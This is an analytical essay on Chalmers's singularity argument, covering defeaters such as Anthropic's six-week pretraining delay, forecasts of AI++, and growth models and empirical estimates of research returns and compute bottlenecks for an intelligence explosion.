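It makes most sense to judge a delay by the deadline in the premise. If AI+ is supposed to follow AI within decades, a sixty-year worldwide moratorium would prevent that, but a six-week pause would not. Some people, however, would put the step from AI+ to AI++ at days, and then a six-week pause is enough to miss the deadline. Many more events therefore count as defeaters when "soon after" means a shorter time. A power cut, a late delivery of chips or a government review of a new model could each excuse a failed prediction measured in days, but none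 of them would matter to one measured in decades.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently chose to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to get through the present stage safely.

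This is a motivational defeater, in Chalmers's terms, since Anthropic chose not to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned how much delay the pause caused, wondering whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

Even if the delay was entirely real, it probably had little effect on when dangerous AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay pushed that date back by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't stop its research.

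Delays that recur in every generation add up to more. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed legislating a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough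 agreement isn't independent confirmation.

None of these delays is a defeater if "soon after" means within decades, and they would hardly matter if it meant within years. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take a much longer slowdown, lasting many years, and it recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying hard to negotiate an international agreement. A slowdown that long could defeat the premises if "soon after" meant within years, but it would have to last for decades to defeat them as Chalmers stipulated them.

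Amodei objects to stopping partly for the reason Chalmers heard at West Point, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. As long as governments and companies think this way, short delays are much more likely than a lasting halt.

### Turning the conditional into a forecast

Chalmers's conclusion doesn't say how likely AI++ is by any particular date. For that we also need the probability that no defeater occurs in the meantime:

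$$P(\text{AI++ and no defeater}) = P(\text{AI++} \mid \text{no defeater}) \times P(\text{no defeater})$$

All three probabilities refer to the same interval. The first factor on the right is the probability of the conditional, which is the chance that AI++ arrives within the interval if nothing interferes. The second factor depends on wars, budgets and politics, and Chalmers accepted that considerations internal to AI can't settle it. If a defeater always stops AI++ from arriving within the interval, the product equals the probability that it arrives in that time. If AI++ sometimes arrives despite a defeater, the true probability is a bit higher.

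Suppose that human-level AI already exists, and that someone is 80% confident that AI++ would follow within twenty years absent defeaters. If the chance of a defeater is 1% a year, the chance of twenty years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The forecast for AI++ within twenty years is then 0.80 × 0.82, or about 65%.

A longer takeoff leaves more time for something to go wrong. If we keep the 80% and assume that AI++ needs the whole interval to arrive, the forecast changes as follows:

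| Length of takeoff | Defeater risk of 1% a year | Defeater risk of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 78% | 73% |
| 20 years | 65% | 44% |
| 80 years | 36% | 7% |

The "absent defeaters" condition hardly matters at either level of risk if takeoff lasts three years, but if it lasts eighty, the condition matters more than any doubt about the premises.

These figures leave out the wait for human-level AI, when defeaters could also occur. If the whole process took three centuries and the chance of a defeater were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be about 5%. Chalmers's cautious time limits make his premises easier to accept, but if the process needs that much time, "absent defeaters" is a very large assumption.

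The forecast, unlike the argument, doesn't depend on how we classify shortages. Say there is a 30% chance that a lack of chips keeps AI++ from arriving in time, the premises are otherwise 80% likely to hold, and the chance of avoiding all other defeaters is 90%. The forecast is about 50% whether we count the shortage against the premises, (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.9, or as a defeater, 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.9). Leaving the shortage out of both factors wrongly gives 72%. This is easy to do if one person defends the premises by calling shortages defeaters, and another then estimates the chance of a defeater by thinking only about wars and bans.

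A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Some defeaters only delay AI++. If each year of work on a twenty-year takeoff carried a 1% chance of a disaster that set research back by ten years, the takeoff would last about two years longer on average, and AI++ would still arrive. Other defeaters become more likely as AI++ gets closer, regardless of how many years that takes. For example, Chalmers suggests that people may turn against AI+ as it approaches. A fast takeoff might give them too little time to act.

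Jesse Prinz argued that a defeater is likely. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz started from Bostrom's simulation argument. If singularities are likely, superintelligent beings will create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Prinz then suggested that our creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Progress toward AI++ would trigger this defeater however long that progress took, so a rapid takeoff would not protect against it.

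Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument but doubted its last step. He expected superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, mostly unobserved, and collect the statistics at the end. He thought the risk of something leaking out was greatest in simulations that somebody was watching, so the creators would have little reason to fear the rest. His answer seems reasonable, although both men were guessing how beings we know nothing about would behave.

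Prinz also worried that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out first. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That answer is fair, because nothing in Prinz's list contradicts a premise. But someone can therefore be 99% sure of the conditional conclusion, share Prinz's fears about weapons and disease, and still expect that superintelligence will never exist.

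## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it slows

How long a takeoff would last depends on how fast machines can improve at each level of intelligence. Several writers have expressed this as a differential equation, in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. Such an equation can give three kinds of growth. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. With hyperbolic growth, doublings get shorter so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If doublings get longer, growth is slower than exponential, though it may still go on forever.

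### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's expectation of an explosive takeoff rests on a simple equation, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimisation power"), and R is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for any of them, so the equation can't be used to predict dates until someone specifies how O and R change as I rises.

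Suppose a machine does all the design work on itself, so that the optimization power O is proportional to the machine's intelligence I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the machine improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

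The difference is large even if both cases start at the same speed. Suppose human engineers, working at a constant rate, double a machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine then takes over with exactly their design ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the machine keeps doubling every 18 months, and a hundredfold gain takes ten years. If recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I, the next doubling takes 13 months, the one after that six and a half, and all later doublings together another six and a half, so the machine passes every finite level of intelligence within 26 months.

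Recalcitrance could also rise, because a system might make the easy improvements early and then have to search longer for each new one. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance and optimisation power both increase linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and growth is only linear. He correctly concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion, but linear growth still passes every level eventually. For example, a machine that starts at an intelligence level of 1 and gains 1 every decade reaches 100 after 990 years.

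He also argues for high recalcitrance from the limits on prediction, which he considers a critical part of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. Better starting assumptions have to come from data, and collecting data depends on the outside world. So a system that only rewrites its own algorithms will run out of improvements. This is a good argument that a limit exists, but we can't tell from it where the limit is. If today's programs are a million times less efficient than their hardware allows, recalcitrance could stay low through a great deal of improvement.

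Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance is also open to question. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a commentary from an online reading group on his book, calls the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak. It identifies overhangs as one of the main considerations, meaning existing hardware or written material that a new AI could exploit immediately. But an overhang can be used only once, and the commentary suggests that people have probably used up both kinds already. The argument for a fast takeoff then depends on a huge increase in optimisation power, first from people becoming interested in the project and later from the machine doing most of the work itself.

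### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as an investment problem. A machine can use its thinking to get more or faster hardware, or to find better algorithms, and either one lets it do more thinking. He called the size of the gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and sorted the possibilities using k, which in a nuclear chain reaction is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

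If k is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle. One argument for a fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Suppose 1,000 units of work yield a gain of log(1,000), or about 6.91. Reinvesting that gain raises the total work to 1,006.91 units, but the logarithm rises by less than 0.01, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, people could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money.

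If k is slightly above 1, there is an intelligence combustion, in which AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and the economy grows faster. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent without waiting for new chip factories.

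However, k alone doesn't determine the speed. Yudkowsky described the first man-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. It had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow only because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that were released late. If the immediately released neutrons had reached the same k without them, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second, or 1,200 times shorter.

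He introduced the reactor as a simple example, not as evidence about AI, but the same arithmetic applies to his scenarios. For the combustion case, he cited Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would double every one to twelve months. A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 years at one doubling a year and less than seven months at one doubling a month. The monthly rate is fast, even though k is only slightly above 1.

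Yudkowsky thought the next step was to write down curves for the returns, so that everyone in the debate could say which historical observations would prove them wrong. Economists already had a suitable equation.

### The research-returns model

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that most recent work on AI takeoff adapts. In it, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

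For AI, A is the level of software, measured by how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

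With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, progress slows down. But once AI can do the research itself, better software means more researchers. As Ord explains, the amount of AI labour is then the computing power devoted to research multiplied by A. If the computing power stays fixed, we can substitute this for L and collect the constants into c:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

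Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. So the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is usually called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but otherwise the numbers differ.) The three cases follow from solving the equation:

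- If r is above 1, growth accelerates and A reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If r is below 1, growth keeps slowing, but A still passes every finite level.

How long this takes is easiest to see by counting doublings. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a hundredfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Date of infinity |
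|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.9 years | 8.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.6 years | 19.9 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 11.4 years | 162 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 99 years | About a million years | Never |

In the bottom two rows, superintelligence arrives eventually but without an explosion, as long as A has no ceiling and enough software progress produces AI++.

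All the times in the table scale with the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, a hundredfold gain takes less than a year at r = 0.8 and just over eight years at r = 0.5. If it takes ten years, the same gain takes 31 years even at r = 2. So whether r is above or below 1 determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not whether the takeoff is rapid.

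The amount of duplicated work also matters, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold gain takes 4.3 years at r = 2 and about 22 years at r = 0.5. Duplication therefore brings the fast and slow cases much closer together for the same values of r.

A rapid takeoff doesn't require infinite growth either. Ord gives the example of an AI whose intelligence, on some measure, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating, but intelligence never reaches infinity in finite time. It would still pass 100 times its starting level in the eleventh month.

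A ceiling could stop the process in any of these cases. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He thinks an explosion might well have several phases. Progress would begin exponentially at a human pace, then accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened each step. Once the steps couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at machine speed, until it levelled off near the ceiling. Even with r well above 1, a low enough ceiling would prevent the process from reaching AI++.

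### Does better software mean better research?

A hundredfold gain in A is enough to run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each would be no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

In another respect, the model may overestimate useful research labour. It assumes that doubling the software's efficiency doubles this labour, but a thousand copies of one brilliant engineer would share the same training and blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. But copies can work on different problems and learn different things, and a company that hires a thousand more engineers usually has to accept weaker candidates, so a thousand copies of its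 best engineer might be worth more than the new hires.

We can allow for this by making labour proportional to A^γ. The condition for acceleration then becomes λγ > β, so γ multiplies r. If r would be 1.2 with perfectly useful copies but γ is 0.5, the effective value of r is 0.6, and progress slows.

### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily. In Jones's equation, A grows steadily only if the extra research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort is therefore λ/β.

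In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models. They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives an r of 1. But they also cite estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research inputs still triple, those estimates give r values of 0.37 and 2.1.

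Estimates for other areas of software range similarly widely. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates for several areas, including computer chess, and notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They found plenty of support for values above 1, but their range also included values below 1, and they warned that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

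Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made estimates for Forethought, a research organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, set these figures beside a new one:

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
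|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since several rely on similar data about staff numbers and software progress. All of them describe research that people did, mostly while computing power was growing quickly. In a software-only explosion, AI would do the research, without that growth in computing power.

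Tadepalli questions whether one number is enough to measure AI progress. In Jones's model, a large enough group of weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

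A software-only explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that only people can do still hold back progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

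For efficiency, Tadepalli pooled four estimates that together imply AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07. For capability, the central estimate of r is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate comes from the length of the tasks that AI can complete and depends on how research work is distributed between short and long tasks. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each time the length doubles, AI can do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

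Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied the inputs across the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth exploded.

Even if Tadepalli's central estimate is right, growth would accelerate only gently. With r at 1.07 and no duplicated work, each doubling in the simple model takes about 96% as long as the last. If the first takes nine months, which matches the recent pace, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes about four and a half years, compared with five years without acceleration.

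Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the whole feedback loop is, including how much researchers gain from better AI. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. To meet the threshold, they would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive.

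The researchers think even the fourfold figure is an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point is rising. The average covers a period that began when AI gave engineers little help, so it may well be too low for the newest models. Their threshold is about as uncertain, because it assumes that r is 1. If r is 2, a gain of about 8% per point would be enough, and the staff's own figure would already exceed that.

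### How fast and how large

Even if we knew r exactly, we couldn't work out how long an explosion would last, because that also depends on its starting speed and on how much room the software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate all three together. They gave a software intelligence explosion about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, counting gains from both hardware and software, although only the software improves in their scenario.

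Davidson and Houlden illustrate such a change with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold improvement in software might do. It might turn 30,000 AIs that match the best human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would also be more capable, exceeding a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert exceeds a median one. Davidson and Houlden call such a system superintelligent. It probably isn't AI++ by Chalmers's definition, since the gap between a person and a mouse is presumably much larger than three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

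So a software explosion could be very fast and still stop before AI++. How far it could go depends on the limits of software, which are the weakest part of the model. The estimates of these limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* came from interviewing people about how efficient AI could become and asking others to review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two people who wrote it agreed that the uncertainty about these limits is much wider than the model allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The two describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

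### Work that doesn't speed up

The simple research-returns model assumes that research needs only more labour. Chalmers's suggestion that faster hardware would shorten each generation has a similar weakness, since thinking is only part of building a machine. Suppose a new model takes ten months to make, with nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for a training run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes a month, so speeding up this work alone can make the project at most ten times faster.

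With a 10% gain per generation, a tenfold speedup would still shorten the takeoff from 98 years to just under ten. The remaining tenth, the training run, may also shrink. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep shortening the training run too. Runs would keep getting shorter until they reached some minimum length, as long as developers used the savings to finish sooner instead of training larger models.

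Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting, or they might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much extra labour can help.

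That limit depends on σ. Suppose labour and computing power are equally important initially and computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers only doubles the total research effort. If σ is 0.8, it increases the effort sixteenfold. Both values rule out an endless explosion, but a σ of 0.8 could still allow more than a decade of progress in a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from prices and purchases at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing power well.

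Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers may need experiments almost as large as the newest models. They counted how many such experiments a company could run instead of using its total computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

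The two results conflict because the price of computing power fell sharply while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But the newest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies spent relatively more on these experiments anyway, which suggests that the experiments had no good substitute.

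The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates forever only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be greater than 1, so if that share were a third, r would have to be above 3.

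Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They based this on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, as it easily could have, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu say the one for large experiments could be badly wrong.

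There is some reason to prefer the pessimistic version, even though the more optimistic one has better data. If total computing power were the right measure, adding the size of the newest models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. Much depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If AIs become better than human researchers at drawing conclusions from small experiments, the same chips will support many more useful experiments.

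Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this directly. AI companies could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra computing power to others, then compare their progress. More cheaply, they could ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Training may be a bottleneck even if experiments aren't. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past software improvements were much more useful for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the software level, but any software level above the amount of compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, raising the software level from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 has no effect without more chips.

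AI could also improve some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose a model uses half its computing on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing at all, the model is only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down once the unimproved part uses most of the computing. A brief acceleration is therefore weak evidence that r will stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at work that is harder to test, including some that AI++ would require.

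But the supply of computing power can grow. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, progress accelerates even though better software alone wouldn't be enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower because they require new chip factories, data centres and power stations.

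## What past research and computing show

Most of the historical evidence on how quickly improvements get harder to find comes from research on chips, drugs, crops and computer games. Chalmers offered one observation, about Alan Turing, the mathematician who described the modern computer before anyone could build one. He wrote that Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was relatively small, yet it seems to explain why Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important. He therefore thought that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation of AI.

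### One early success

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that Turing's case is a single data point, and an unusually favourable one. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries or run short of resources. A sceptic can accept that proportionality held then and still doubt that it would hold for dozens of later generations.

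He also objects that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justifying the step. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could drop intelligence and talk only about design ability, since his argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself. But then Turing's machines would need some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since his designs are evidence that it was large.

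Both objections seem right, and we can't use the example to predict speed either. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, but no electronic computer ran a stored program until 1948.

### Proportional but slow

Thorstad points out that proportionality leads to an explosion only if the improvements come "quickly enough". Even exponential growth can be too slow. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years.

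According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, he argues against a fast takeoff, the hypothesis that AI will become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. He gives five reasons to doubt it, but says they don't make such growth physically impossible.

Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so he thinks we need excellent evidence before expecting one. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

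A commenter on another summary of this Global Priorities Institute working paper replied that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so continued hyperbolic growth wouldn't be extraordinary. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that growth in US output per person has been relatively stable, or even declining, since 1870. In any case, the burden of proof falls only on people who expect AI++ soon, because slow growth is common and could also lead to AI++.

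### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the main semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Other ways of counting the industry's research put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold.

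This is also evidence about generation times. Eighteen times the effort only kept the doublings from taking longer. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, and each doubling had taken as much work as it actually did, the progress of those 43 years would have taken about 250 years, so the chips of 2014 would still have arrived, but much later.

As the same commenter pointed out, progress can also accelerate while researchers become less productive, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. According to the figures for chips, each doubling made researchers about 13% less productive at achieving the next. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled their number. Total research output would then have risen by about 75% per doubling, and each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the last.

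Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in semiconductor research productivity to the rapid growth of research effort rather than to unusual difficulty. The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.2 for chips. That is the lowest positive value in their study, compared with more than 3 for the US economy and 7.2 for research on corn seed. Thorstad's best-known example is therefore the field where a self-improving researcher would have had the easiest time.

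Research can become more productive before it gets harder. Years of life saved per publication on cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Thorstad accepts that productivity may rise at first, but argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't prevent it. That seems right, but using AI could still change how much research gets done.

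Thorstad uses the same data against Bostrom, who supported his model of explosive growth by supposing that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort wasn't constant, but his conclusion that hardware became harder to improve in Bostrom's sense doesn't follow. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed gain, whereas the data measure the effort needed for a doubling. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times as much effort as one in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors to a chip, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. The objection to Bostrom works only if intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

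### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next reason is that one slow component can hold back a whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, but a factory that takes three years to build only delays AI++. He also suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, which would limit further improvement no matter how much time passed.

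Physical limits could also stop progress below AI++, in which case superintelligence would never exist. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely creates dangerous heat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But he argues only that growth will slow as it approaches such limits, and Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence.

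Computing power can also grow by adding chips, even if transistors stop shrinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, far faster than Moore's law. At that rate, the largest models in 2030 could be trained with about 3,000 times as much computing power as today's. But most of this growth comes from buying more chips, and spending can't keep growing that fast for decades.

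### Exponential computing, linear gains

Thorstad's last reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. He relies on Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who compared the two in five fields. A tenfold increase in computing power went with these gains:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points |
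| Go | 246 Elo rating points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells, after allowing for wells getting harder to find |

Each equal step in performance therefore took ten times as much computing power as the last. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, although the protein result rests on only five data points. These shares probably understate the contribution of algorithms, because algorithms and computing power improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, needed a supercomputer that examined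 200 million positions a second.

Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistor count, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he thinks few people would believe. Chalmers doesn't have to accept this, since his thesis relates a designer's intelligence to its designs, not to its transistor count. But if each equal gain in intelligence needs ten times the hardware, a rapid takeoff needs either an extraordinary supply of chips or much better algorithms.

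One reply is that the choice of scale is arbitrary. On the Elo scale, a chess player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and one with a 242-point lead about four times as many. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 242 rating points, which multiplies the odds by about four, so chess progress is linear when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds.

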